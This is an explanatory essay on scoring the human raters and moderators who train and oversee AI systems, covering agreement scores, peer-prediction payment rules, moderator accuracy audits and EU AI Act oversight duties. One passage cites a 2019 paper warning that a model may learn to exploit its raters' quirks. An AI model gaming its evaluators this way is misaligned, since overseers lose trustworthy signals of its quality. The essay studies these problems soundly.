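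Salomons (2026) writes in *digital boss* that he responded by moving the mouse around the desk while he read. He also stopped taking tasks that involved long texts or videos, because they lowered his score however well he did them. This is almost pure metric-chasing. If other raters behaved similarly, the tasks that needed the most attention went to people who didn't understand the score or didn't care about it.

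Timers cause a similar problem. In the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey, 69% of respondents had to meet an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. More than 60% skipped tasks or passed them on at least occasionally for this reason. Letting raters skip tasks without penalty may protect the data, since they would otherwise have to guess.

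But many can't afford to. The Telus worker said that a rater may get five minutes to check a three-hour YouTube video, and is paid for only those five minutes. Someone on $14 an hour who spends ten minutes on the video effectively earns $7 an hour. Outlier workers could lose more, because they got nothing if a task expired after its one-hour limit. On one project they had two hours to make an AI system misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't, which gave them a reason to count a borderline reply as misbehavior.

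In late 2024, Google's guidelines also stopped encouraging raters to pass specialised content to someone with the right knowledge and began encouraging them to rate the parts they understand. This gets more tasks finished, but a confident rating from someone who understood half the reply looks the same in the data as one from an expert.

### What an agreement score measures

These time measures don't show whether a rating was good, so companies often compare raters with one another or with their own researchers. Agreement is lower than an outsider might expect.

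| Who was compared | How often they agreed |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's summary raters with one another, 2020 | 72% |
| InstructGPT's screened raters with one another, 2022 | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT's unscreened raters with one another, 2022 | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's researchers with its raters, 2022 | About 63% |

Two people choosing at random would agree on half of all two-way comparisons, so 63% is not much better than chance. But the rows can't be ranked by agreement alone, because close comparisons produce more disagreement than easy ones. In the summary project, described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), agreement with the researchers ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the rater and how hard the comparison was.

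The two InstructGPT rows are odd because contractors who had not taken the screening test agreed with one another more often than the screened group did. OpenAI had this unscreened group judge the finished model to see whether it pleased people who had not supplied its training data. The result suggests that the test was not what made the raters agree. The screening may still have been useful, because it tested agreement with the researchers, and the two groups may have seen different outputs.

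*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) says that Anthropic favoured crowdworkers who had sophisticated and varied conversations with the AI, guessing that they would also judge replies well. Anthropic measured their agreement with its researchers only after selecting them.

Agreement of 73% has at least two very different explanations. Perhaps every comparison has a right answer and each rater independently finds it 84% of the time, which gives

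$$0.84^2 + 0.16^2 \approx 0.73$$

Or perhaps nobody makes mistakes, but raters all share a preference on only 46% of comparisons and are evenly split on the rest. Two raters will then agree by chance on half of the remaining 54%, which again gives 73%. The company should train its raters better in the first case, but in the second, training them to agree would destroy information about what users want.

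The score is no better at judging individuals. A company might have ten raters, two of them pharmacists, compare 100 pairs of replies about medicines. On 80 pairs, everyone picks the better reply. On the other 20, the more confident-sounding reply gives a dangerous dose, and only the pharmacists notice. Each pharmacist then agrees with colleagues 82% of the time, and each of the other eight raters 96% of the time. A careless rater who misread 20 easy pairs would score about the same as the pharmacists. If the company removes everyone below 90%, it loses the careless rater and also both pharmacists, the only raters who could spot the wrong doses.

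Raters who know about the threshold can also protect themselves by guessing what others will choose. The agreement score then rises, and the company may take that as an improvement in quality.

*BeaverTails* shows how hard such an improvement is to interpret. Over two months, agreement in its quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92%. Early on, raters and researchers had disagreed about subjects such as gun control and marijuana legalisation, and about whether a wrong answer counts as harmful. The researchers decided that their criteria were too simple and rewrote them, which raised agreement by about 15%. They also talked with the team managing the raters almost daily. Some of the rise was surely real progress, because raters should apply the definition of harm in their instructions, but on gun control they may just have learned the researchers' views.

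Raters can disagree because of how the question is posed. *Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave a single overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Apparently some of them saw the same strengths and weaknesses in a reply but weighed them differently. Splitting the question removes that disagreement without telling raters what to think.

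In OpenAI's summary project, removing raters with low agreement did not help, but taking the majority view of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Three labels cost more than one, but the company doesn't have to decide which raters should lose work.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

A simple majority vote counts careful and careless raters equally. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a better method, which estimates each rater's reliability using only the labels that several raters give the same items. Their example used several anaesthetists' assessments of the same patients.

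It starts from a provisional answer to each item, such as the majority view, and works out how often each rater departs from those answers and in which direction. Then it recalculates the answers, giving the raters who seem more reliable more weight, and repeats both steps until the numbers settle. If $T_i$ is the true answer to item $i$, the recalculation is

$$P(T_i = k \mid \text{labels}) \propto \pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k,\,l_{ij}}$$

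where $\pi_k$ is how common answer $k$ is, $l_{ij}$ is the label that rater $j$ gave, and $\theta^{(j)}_{k,l}$ is the probability that rater $j$ gives label $l$ when the truth is $k$.

Suppose one rater who is right 90% of the time prefers reply A, while two who are right 60% of the time prefer B. If A and B were equally likely to be better initially, the first rater's vote gives odds of 9 to 1 for A. The other two votes each give odds of 1.5 to 1 for B, or 2.25 to 1 together. The combined odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A, so the more accurate rater outweighs the other two. The method also gives no weight to the labels of a rater who calls everything harmful, because a label that never varies carries no information.

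The method assumes, however, that raters make their mistakes independently. On the 20 disputed pairs, either the two pharmacists each made 20 mistakes or their eight colleagues all made the same 20. If mistakes are independent, the second explanation is extremely improbable, so the method rates the eight as 100% accurate and the pharmacists as 80% accurate, when the reverse is true. More pairs of the same kind would only make the method more certain of this wrong result.

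Raters who have the same instructions, time limits and habits are likely to make the same mistakes. If they have five minutes to choose between two replies, for example, they may all prefer the longer one. The company can find such errors only with evidence from outside the group, such as gold questions that a pharmacist wrote or a slow recheck of a random sample. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, a 2019 OpenAI paper, called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people whose labels had trained it, because the model may have learned to exploit their quirks.

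### Disagreement as information

Some researchers now preserve disagreement among raters instead of removing it. In 2023, researchers at Google and elsewhere published DICES, a dataset of many people's judgments of whether a chatbot's replies are safe. One part has 350 conversations that 123 people rated, and the other has 990 conversations with 60 to 70 ratings each. DICES keeps every rating, along with details such as the rater's age, gender and ethnicity. Researchers can therefore see whether one group finds a reply unsafe when the majority does not, which three ratings per conversation would be too few to show.

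PRISM, which followed in 2024, covers a wider range of people. Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues collected ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. PRISM found that the choice of raters affected which models ranked highest. A company that recruits all its raters in one country may therefore get a reliable measure of that country's preferences, but not of other people's.

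In *Diverging Preferences* (2025), Michael Zhang and colleagues sorted the causes of disagreement between raters into vague tasks, the style of the replies, refusals to answer, and plain errors. They concluded that most disagreements did not fit the usual assumption that disagreement is noise. They also found that standard reward models did not distinguish well between a reply that everybody preferred and one that a divided group narrowly preferred. A chatbot trained with such a model could learn to favor a contested style as strongly as factual accuracy.

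Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' inconsistencies can lean in particular directions, so a split vote doesn't reliably show how opinion is divided. But removing the most inconsistent raters can reverse the majority verdict, so that isn't a neutral correction.

A company can use disagreement without deciding in advance what caused it. It could keep the individual labels along with the majority view, and ask raters on both sides of a split to explain their choice in a sentence. It can check an explanation like "The dose is ten times too high" in a minute, and if the explanation is true, the size of the majority doesn't matter. "I prefer the friendlier one" can't be checked, but it suggests that users may differ too. Raters still need to be able to answer honestly without losing pay, and some economists have designed payment rules that reward unpopular answers when they are honest.

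### Cheats and honest dissenters

A strong objection to tolerating disagreement is that some of it comes from raters who are not doing the job. The rater who told Cox about deliberately choosing the worst reply was trying to sabotage the models' training. That rater and the pharmacist both disagree with their colleagues, and a company that can't tell such raters apart must either keep bad data or lose good raters.

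Agreement scores catch this kind of sabotage, at least while saboteurs are rare. They also catch raters who click at random, since they match any other rater only about half the time on a two-way choice. A company can tell a random clicker from a dissenter by repeating some comparisons a few weeks later, with the replies in the opposite order so that someone who always clicks on the left doesn't look consistent. With ten repeats, a random clicker has about a 5% chance of matching their earlier answers at least eight times, while a dissenter who sticks to the same view nine times in ten has a 93% chance.

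Raters who paste in a chatbot's answer are harder to catch. If several of them use the same chatbot, they will tend to agree and to make the same mistakes, so they may score highly on both the agreement score and the Dawid–Skene method. They may also pass the repeat test. The developer then pays for human judgment but trains its model partly on another model's answers.

Mercor told Cox that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes any expert it confirms has broken this rule. One contractor who admitted using AI showed Cox a termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work.

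Confirming a breach is difficult. The internal document Cox saw forbids the people who check raters' work from using AI detection tools, on the ground that the tools are unreliable. The checkers also may not use AI, even for grammar or translation. They have to rely on their own impressions, and they often ask one another in chat channels whether a piece of work looks like AI. "Usually the answer is yes," one contractor said. Their colleagues may well be right most of the time, but posting an example with that question already suggests the answer.

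A low agreement score or a suspicious style is therefore a better reason to review a rater's work than to dismiss the rater. Few raters currently get such a review. Only 14% of respondents to the AWU-CWA and TechEquity survey said the standards for staying in good standing were completely clear. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that people without it had marked down the worker's answers, and that managers often advised doing more tasks to raise the average instead of handling an appeal properly.

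An auditor could often settle the matter by asking the rater to explain a few recent choices, including some unpopular ones. The pharmacist could do so easily, but somebody who had pasted in the answers probably couldn't. A twenty-minute conversation with a rater paid $15 an hour costs $5, plus the auditor's time. A company with ten thousand contractors can't talk to all of them every week, but it could talk to the ones it is about to remove.

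## Scoring raters when no answer key exists

A company that can't question thousands of raters about their choices could try to pay them in a way that rewards honesty. Gold questions do this only for cases that somebody has already settled. For other cases, the obvious method is to pay raters for agreeing with one another.

But paying raters for agreement rewards conformity and discards what the better-informed raters know. A rater who thinks a reply is harmful but expects 65% of colleagues to call it harmless can earn nearly twice as much by saying "harmless". *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024), a review of more than 25 alternatives, gives the example of a player who must label a picture and recognises an Iberian lynx. Few other players will know the species, so the player is more likely to match them by writing "lynx".

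### Peer prediction

Economists and computer scientists have designed a family of payment rules, called peer prediction, that are meant to reward honest reporting without needing a correct answer to check against. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original version in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2004; journal version 2005). The company uses a rater's answer to forecast a colleague's answer, then pays the rater according to how accurate the forecast is.

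The original example is about product reviews, but the same numbers can be used for chatbot replies. Half of the replies are safe and half are risky. Raters judge a safe reply harmless 85% of the time and a risky one harmless 45% of the time, so 65% of all judgments are "harmless". A rater who finds a reply harmful has some evidence that it is risky, and should lower their estimate of the chance that the next rater will call it harmless from 65% to 54%. A rater who finds it harmless should raise that estimate to 71%.

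Even the first rater still expects a colleague to say "harmless", so paying for agreement would encourage a false answer. Under peer prediction, the company instead pays the logarithm of the probability that its forecast gave to the colleague's actual answer. For a rater who thinks the reply is harmful, the average scores are

$$\text{honest: } 0.54\ln 0.54 + 0.46\ln 0.46 \approx -0.69$$

$$\text{false: } 0.54\ln 0.71 + 0.46\ln 0.29 \approx -0.75$$

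The honest answer scores higher on average because the logarithm is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster does best on average by giving the true probabilities. If each point is worth a dollar, the company can add $1.24 to every payment so that nobody owes money. The honest answer then earns 55 cents on average and the false one 49 cents.

To calculate the forecasts, the company must know how common risky replies are and how often raters judge each kind of reply harmful. Miller and colleagues suggest estimating this from past ratings. Raters must also share the company's estimates, or at least trust its calculation, and care only about their average pay. Raters who know, for example, that this week's colleagues are unusually lenient may earn more by misreporting their judgment. The company could let raters report such beliefs separately, but that would complicate the job.

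Under these conditions honesty is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no rater can gain by changing only their own behaviour. This guarantee holds only if the other raters are honest, and there can be other equilibria. If everybody always says "harmless", each rater in the example earns 90 cents a reply without reading anything, while honest raters average about 61 cents. A lone rater who switched to "harmful" would get only 62 cents.

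*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings for the simplest case, with two raters, one task and two possible answers. They proved that any scoring rule that asks raters only for their answers and makes honesty an equilibrium also has an equilibrium that pays more, in which the answers reveal nothing.

### The Bayesian truth serum

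Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, spares the company from having to know the raters' beliefs in advance. Each rater gives an answer and also forecasts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer scores well if it turns out to be more common than the raters forecast:

$$\text{information score} = \ln\frac{\text{actual share}}{\text{average forecast share}}$$

If 30% of raters say "harmful" but their average forecast (a geometric mean) was 20%, that answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41. "Harmless" scores ln(0.70/0.80), or about −0.13, although more than twice as many raters chose it. A second part of the score rewards accurate forecasts, so that raters take the forecasting seriously.

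The method works because people who hold an opinion have reason to think it more common than other people do. In the earlier example, a rater who finds a reply harmful expects 46% of colleagues to agree, while one who finds it harmless expects only 29% to call it harmful. The average forecast must fall between the two, so the first rater expects "harmful" to be more common than that average. If the pool is very large and everyone else is honest, this rater can expect an information score of about 0.15 for saying "harmful" and −0.19 for saying "harmless", despite still believing that most colleagues will say "harmless". Paying for agreement gives raters no such incentive to report an opinion they expect to be in the minority.

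Honesty is an equilibrium here only if raters start with the same beliefs, draw the same conclusions from the same evidence and reason correctly about probabilities. Lehmann points out that respondents in published datasets often start with very different beliefs. The original version also needs a large pool of raters, though later ones work with two or three. Raters can also collude. If everyone says "harmless" and forecasts that everyone else will, they all score zero without having to read anything. Honest raters do no better on average in the usual version, because gains and losses cancel out.

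### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh used several tasks per rater to keep that kind of collusion from raising scores. A rater gains a point for agreeing with a colleague about the same reply. The company then compares the rater's answer about a second reply with the colleague's answer about a third, and deducts a point if they match. Raters don't know which replies the company will use for which comparison.

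In the running example, a rater who thinks a reply is harmful faces this choice:

| Answer | Chance of matching on the same reply | Chance of matching on an unrelated reply | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 46% | 35% | +0.11 |
| Harmless | 54% | 65% | −0.11 |

Honest raters average 0.08 points a reply, because they agree 62.5% of the time on the same reply and 54.5% of the time on unrelated ones. Raters who all say "harmless" every time agree completely in both cases, so they score zero. With two possible answers, no strategy scores higher than honesty, and the only other one that scores as high is for everyone to swap the two labels.

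Raters using a five-point scale can raise their scores by agreeing to report every 2 as a 1, because a reply that one rater gives a 1 is more likely than usual to get a 2 from another. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer grades from online courses, covering 104 questions. The condition that rules out this strategy held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades, and for none with more.

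The Correlated Agreement method treats two answers as matching if one makes the other more likely than usual. If a 1 from one rater makes a 2 from another more likely, those scores count as agreement, so neither rater gains by changing their score to match the other's. On average, no strategy scores higher than honesty, and answering without looking always scores lower. The company has to know which answers count as matches, but it can estimate this if raters complete enough tasks. The drawback is that raters may have no incentive to make some distinctions. If "ape" and "monkey" always count as a match, a rater loses nothing by calling every ape a monkey.

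These guarantees assume that a rater learns only one thing from a reply, an opinion of it, but raters can also see its length. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth: Peer-Prediction Makes Things Worse* (2016) shows that raters can score higher by coordinating on an easily observed signal like this than by reporting their true opinions. If half the replies are long, and every rater calls long replies harmless and short ones harmful, they agree every time on the same reply and half the time on unrelated ones. They then score 0.5 points per reply, about six times what honest raters get in the example. Raters who paste in answers from the same chatbot would score well for the same reason.

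### Tests on people

In *Trick or Treat*, Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014) ran the first controlled online experiment on whether people settle on the honest equilibrium. They recruited players on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and told them a Halloween story in which each player secretly receives a sweet from a house of unknown type, then tells a clown whether it was M&M's or gummy bears. The clown pays each player based on that player's claim and the claims of others. Players couldn't talk to one another, but they saw a summary of everyone's earlier claims.

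In the first version, groups of three played 20 rounds. A player earned an average of 91 cents a round if everyone was honest, and $1.50 if everyone always claimed M&M's. By the end, about 46% of the groups had settled on always claiming M&M's, and about 5% on telling the truth. In another version, Gao and colleagues cut the payment for unanimous claims to 15 cents, while honesty earned an average of 50 cents. That stopped nearly all the unanimous claims, but no group settled on honesty. Other players received 90 cents a round whatever they said, and two-thirds of them told the truth in every round.

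This is strong evidence against the early rules, but it makes a flat wage look better than it is. A player who has received a sweet knows what it is, whereas a rater has to read two long replies to form an opinion, and a flat wage gives them no reason to read carefully. Players also had 20 rounds with the same people, which makes coordination easier than it would be for raters the company pairs at random. The experiment did not test the multi-task rules, under which always claiming M&M's would have earned nothing. Shnayder and colleagues mention another study, with many possible answers, in which uninformative equilibria did not seem to be a problem.

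Peer betting, a related method, did better in an experiment by Baillon, Peker and van der Zee, which Lehmann describes. Participants guessed which of two boxes was the right one, and could do extra unpaid work to draw a marble from that box as a clue. Those whose pay depended on other participants' guesses did more of this work than those paid a flat fee, but less than those whose pay depended on guessing correctly. The extra work made their guesses more accurate. The researchers explained the payments in full and never hinted that honesty was best, so this is fairly good evidence that comparing people with one another can make them try harder.

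Lehmann also reports small but statistically significant improvements in two studies of a multi-question rule, one of students grading classmates and one of online workers answering questions about themselves. It isn't clear that the participants understood the rule in either study.

Most tests of the Bayesian truth serum are less informative, because the researchers assured people that honesty would earn them the most instead of explaining the scoring. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it works quite well. In one Weaver and Prelec experiment, people said they would give away 77% of their earnings when the question was hypothetical, but gave 44% when the money was real. Those who were told that truthful answers paid best said they would give 47%. The assurance might have worked as well with no scoring rule behind it. It may also be untrue, since whether honesty earns the most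 depends on what everyone else does, and raters who compare their pay would eventually find out.

In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec left out the assurance and showed participants only their scores. As the experiment went on, participants claimed to recognise fewer names that the researchers had made up, which suggests that people can learn from the scores alone. But Lehmann finds the evidence for these methods as a whole "limited and generally weak", and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business.

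### Recent work on AI raters and language models

Researchers have recently adapted the rules to the ratings that AI developers collect. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) addresses a problem with the usual guarantees. They are about average pay, which is not what raters care about when a company uses the score to decide who gets a bonus or keeps working.

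Suppose a company uses the multi-task rule and suspends any rater whose total falls below zero. Raters who had all agreed to say "harmless" would never be suspended. But with the 0.08-point average from the running example, and fresh replies for each comparison, an honest rater would have more than a one-in-four chance of a negative total after ten scored replies, and about a one-in-nine chance after a hundred.

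Zhang and colleagues therefore want a stronger guarantee, that honesty gives a rater the best chance of reaching any threshold the company chooses. They found that no existing rule naturally provides this without strong assumptions, and designed one that does when there are two possible answers. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) extends the guarantee to rankings, which matter because raters often put several replies in order. A rater's pay depends on how many pairs of items the rater and a randomly chosen colleague put in the same order. Yu proves that honesty is best under several standard models of how people rank things. Yu also tested the rule on simulated data and a dataset of real people's sushi preferences, but these tests don't show how paid raters would respond to it.

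Peer prediction can also score language models, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses those scores to train them. Unlike human raters, models can apply a complicated rule without getting bored. The paper calls the assumption of shared starting beliefs the biggest barrier to practical use, and proves that a large and diverse pool of models can make up for differences in those beliefs. But that diversity may be hard to get, because developers train many models on similar text, and models that share a mistake will confirm each other's wrong answers.

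Such a rule is also easy to get wrong. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026), which describes AI agents that help with economic theory, reports an attempt to reward honest grading. The project's internal reviewer rejected it because the number used to score each grader was unrelated to that grader's own opinion. A grader who gave everyone the same mark would have done at least as well as an honest one.

### Experts, small payments and spot checks

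Even a well-designed rule can penalize the rater who knows most. Suppose a fifth of a large pool are pharmacists, and only they notice that the more confident of two replies gives a dangerous dose. A pharmacist can expect 20% of the other raters to choose the safe reply and 80% the dangerous one. If each answer is right half the time across all tasks, the multi-task rule gives the pharmacist an average of −0.3 points for honestly choosing the safe reply and +0.3 for choosing the dangerous one.

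The rule fails because it assumes that raters' own opinions are their best guide to what colleagues will say, but a pharmacist also knows what laypeople tend to miss. Miller and colleagues compare this to "Yes Men", employees who say what they think the boss will say. They recommend asking about each aspect separately, so that raters' answers cover everything relevant they know. Here the company could ask everyone which reply is clearer, and ask only pharmacists whether the dose is right.

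The Bayesian truth serum does better in this case. If the pharmacists forecast that 20% will choose the safe reply and everybody else forecasts 2%, the average forecast is about 3%, so the safe reply scores about 1.8 and the dangerous one about −0.2. But this only works if enough raters share the knowledge. If only one of a hundred raters is a pharmacist and the others forecast 2%, the safe reply scores about −0.7, which penalises the only rater who noticed the danger.

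Payments can also be too small to motivate careful reading. InstructGPT's screened raters agreed about 73% of the time, which is 23 percentage points better than chance if each answer is equally common. Under the multi-task rule, a careful rater would therefore average 0.23 points a reply, and one who didn't read would average zero. If reading a reply takes five minutes and the rater's time is worth $15 an hour, the company has to pay at least $5.43 a point to cover that time. The rater could then gain or lose $5.43 on a single reply, over four times the $1.25 that the time is worth. At 10 cents a point there would be little risk, but careful reading would earn only about two cents extra a reply.

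If someone trustworthy can check a few answers, a simpler option is to recheck a random sample of replies, pay raters for accuracy on those and pay a fixed amount for the rest. *Incentivizing Evaluation with Peer Prediction and Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao et al.) shows that this gives stronger incentives than many peer-prediction rules, and needs less checking than combining those rules with checks. A $20 reward for accuracy on a random 5% of replies pays the same on average as $1 on every reply, and raters can understand the scheme without mathematics. They also gain nothing by guessing what their colleagues think, although they may start guessing what the checker thinks.

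## Reviewers: testing the people who approve or override AI decisions

People whose work is spot-checked have a reason to guess what the checker will say. Facebook made this guessing part of the job for thousands of content moderators, who decide whether posts break its rules. Like other reviewers, they work through a queue of cases with little time for each.

### Facebook's accuracy score

For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees at the Phoenix office of Cognizant, a Facebook contractor. A moderator Newton calls Miguel judged up to 400 posts a day, spending less than 30 seconds on each. He had to decide whether a post broke the rules and, if so, which rule. If he correctly removed a post but cited the wrong rule, that counted as an error.

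Each week Facebook randomly picked 50 or 60 of Miguel's roughly 1,500 decisions. A quality assurance worker at Cognizant, who earned a dollar an hour more than Miguel, reviewed those posts, and Facebook staff rechecked some of that work. Miguel's accuracy score was the rate at which these auditors agreed with him. Facebook's target was 95%, and moderators who fell below it could lose their jobs.

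As with raters' gold questions, the sample was too small for a threshold as strict as 95%. With 55 audited posts a week, a moderator who matches the auditors 97% of the time in the long run would still fall below it in about 23% of weeks.

Miguel had a more basic objection. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," he told Newton, so if he and the auditor both allowed an obvious heroin sale, the decision would count as correct. So the safest decision for a moderator was the one the auditor was most likely to make.

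That does no harm when the auditor applies the rules correctly. Facebook wanted moderators to apply a single policy rather than their own opinions, and Miguel left up posts he found offensive because the rules allowed them. Lower courts similarly have to follow settled law.

But the policy guidance changed almost daily, and during breaking news managers posted contradictory instructions. Six people told Newton that they had made mistakes because an outdated post was at the top of their feed. An auditor who had read the same outdated post would have scored those mistakes as accurate and taken a point from a moderator who had followed the newer instruction.

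Moderators could appeal an auditor's ruling, which they called "getting the point back". Some confronted auditors in the car park. One auditor, Randy, said that five or six times in a year, moderators had tried to intimidate him into changing a ruling, and he began bringing a gun to work. Cognizant later made appeals harder by requiring a subject expert to approve them first. Every moderator Newton asked said managers discouraged them from raising questions with Facebook, apparently for fear of annoying the client. So the moderators, who knew best where the rules were unclear, had little chance to tell Facebook, which wrote them.

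Facebook replied that these accounts did not reflect most contractors' daily experience. A dozen interviews are too few to show how common the intimidation was, but the score is flawed however common it was.

### How platforms score moderators now

Accuracy targets were already stricter elsewhere in 2019. Moderators at Cognizant's Tampa office had to reach 98%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook content moderators describe the total depravity of their jobs* (2019).

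Gebrekidan (2026) describes similar methods in *Unveiling*, which draws on interviews with eleven TikTok workers in London, conducted before the company's mass layoffs there in August 2025. When moderators disagreed about a post, a quality analyst settled the case. Julius, a former moderator, said that anyone who scored below 90% at least three times in a row went on a "performance improvement plan", which he described as a way of getting rid of people.

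Julius also said that someone who did 0.2% better than a colleague might get a bonus that the colleague missed. If he meant accuracy, the company was mostly rewarding luck. It would have to audit roughly 140,000 decisions by each moderator to reliably tell one who is right 92% of the time from one who is right 92.2% of the time.

Much of a moderator's pay can depend on these scores. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) reports that performance bonuses can make up a quarter of a moderator's total salary. Many workers interviewed for UNI Global Union's *The People Behind the Screens* said productivity bonuses made up as much as half of theirs. One Colombian moderator told the union that the quality standard changed every month.

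In Kenya, scores also affect contract renewals and discipline, according to AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026). A former worker there said that people could lose bonuses and shifts for disagreeing with an automated quality assessment. If that is right, the arrangement defeats its purpose, because a company that employs people to catch a machine's mistakes is using a machine to penalise them for disagreeing.

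These accounts come mostly from unions, campaigners and workers with grievances, so they are weak evidence of how common each practice is. But they describe the same basic design, in which an accuracy score affects pay and job security.

Platforms are giving more moderation decisions to software. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported in March that Meta, which owns Facebook, would rely less on outside contractors. In Meta's internal tests, language models made 13% fewer errors on average, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

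The remaining human reviewers increasingly audit software instead of deciding cases. Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), writing from inside Meta, report in *Accounting for Trust and Safety* that automated systems now make the decision on essentially every eligible post unless the law requires a person. Staff estimate the error rate from samples, but they use the same rulebook, training and tools as the system they measure. If the staff and the system misread a rule in the same way, the audit results will still look good.

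Agarwal and colleagues therefore propose a check that needs no auditors. When a platform restores a post on appeal without new evidence, it in effect admits that removing the post was a mistake. If a platform removes a million posts and restores 47,000 of them this way, at least 4.7% of the removals were apparently wrong. The platform has then missed a target error rate of 3%, unless more than 36% of the restorations were mistaken.

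Most people never appeal, but this doesn't undermine the count, because missing appeals can only make it too low. A low count doesn't prove that few decisions were wrong, however, and a platform could keep it low by rejecting valid appeals. The proposal is still theoretical.

### Does scoring by agreement change decisions?

Moderators' accounts show that they had a reason to conform, but not how often they did. Community Notes, a programme on the social network X, provides more direct evidence. Volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate whether each note is helpful. An algorithm then publishes notes rated helpful by people who usually disagree with each other.

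In September 2022 the platform began scoring the volunteers as well. They gained points when their rating matched the algorithm's final decision on a note and lost points when it didn't. Newcomers needed enough points before they could write notes. *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared ratings before and after the change, estimating each volunteer's viewpoint by running the platform's published algorithm on the ratings.

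The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who remained moved closer to the centre. An influx of different people could have caused this, so Alimohammadi and colleagues followed 1,202 volunteers who were active both before and after. The correlation between a volunteer's rating and how well the note fitted their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also attracted relatively fewer notes.

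They conclude that volunteers were conforming strategically, but the evidence is only suggestive. The timing fits, but Elon Musk bought the company in late October 2022, which could have changed both who took part and what they argued about. The correlation would also have fallen if volunteers had started judging notes on their merits instead of by political side, which is roughly the programme's aim.

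Alimohammadi and colleagues would instead give more weight to volunteers whose ratings are predictable once the model has accounted for their usual viewpoint. A consistent dissenter would then keep some influence. But a specialist who normally agrees with everyone and occasionally spots a serious error would look unpredictable, and might lose influence because of the ratings that matter most.

### What the EU AI Act requires

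The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the companies that develop high-risk AI systems (providers) and the organisations that use them (deployers). Article 14 requires providers to design each system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This includes being able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

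These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. For systems built into other products, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, explains that the delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which contain both articles.

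Since the list includes employment, software that scores reviewers may itself count as high-risk and need a human overseer.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The article requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias.

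Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this duty falls on the wrong party, because automation bias depends partly on motivation and working conditions, which the deployer controls. A provider can display a warning next to every recommendation, but it can't stop a manager from demanding 80 files a day. They also doubt that regulators could easily enforce the duty, because proving that a reviewer relied too much on a machine requires knowing the right decision, and people disagree about what that is in many cases.

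### Six ways to institutionalise distrust

In 2023 Johann Laux, a legal scholar at Oxford, proposed designing oversight on the assumption that overseers will sometimes fail. He took the idea from democratic theory. Elections, courts and fixed terms are all based on some distrust of officials, and these limits give citizens better reason to trust their government.

Laux distinguishes overseers who take part in a decision from those who check it afterwards. A doctor who considers an AI system's diagnosis before treating a patient is a first-degree overseer, and an auditor who later examines the hospital's records is a second-degree one. Either may lack competence or have bad incentives. A tired doctor may accept the system's diagnosis to save time, and an auditor may be lenient with a company that could hire the auditor's firm again.

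His six principles are meant mainly for public bodies. They differ in how much they would change an individual overseer's incentives.

| Principle | Example | Effect on the overseer's incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Show by experiment that oversight works before using the AI system | Little, unless testing continues and has consequences |
| Periodical mandates | Rotate outside auditors | Strong, if the audited company doesn't choose the next one |
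| Collective decisions | Have several people decide | Mixed, because each may rely on the others |
| Limited powers for each institution | Have separate bodies check one another | Strong, if neither depends on the other for work |
| Justiciability and accountability | Allow appeals and claims for damages | Strong, but it favours people who complain |
| Transparency | Publish the methods and test results | Mostly affects the organisation |

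Rotation works for the same reason as single terms for judges in Strasbourg, but the auditor still needs other clients, and a reputation for leniency may attract them. Having a regulator assign auditors would remove this incentive too. Laux concedes that auditors who rotate lose the experience they have built up with a system.

Decisions made by two people can be less reliable than decisions made by one. The AI Act requires at least two people to confirm certain biometric identifications. If each independently spots 80% of false matches, together they spot 96%. If each is less careful because a colleague is also checking, and spots only 50%, together they spot 75%, which is less than one careful person would spot alone. Asking them to record their answers separately would reduce conformity, but it would not reduce the temptation to rely on the other person's check.

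Appeals give reviewers a strong reason to avoid mistakes that people complain about, such as wrongly refusing someone a benefit, but not mistakes like wrongly granting one, which the recipient won't appeal. Liability can also be lopsided. A doctor who risks a lawsuit for overriding the AI, but not for following it, will tend to follow it.

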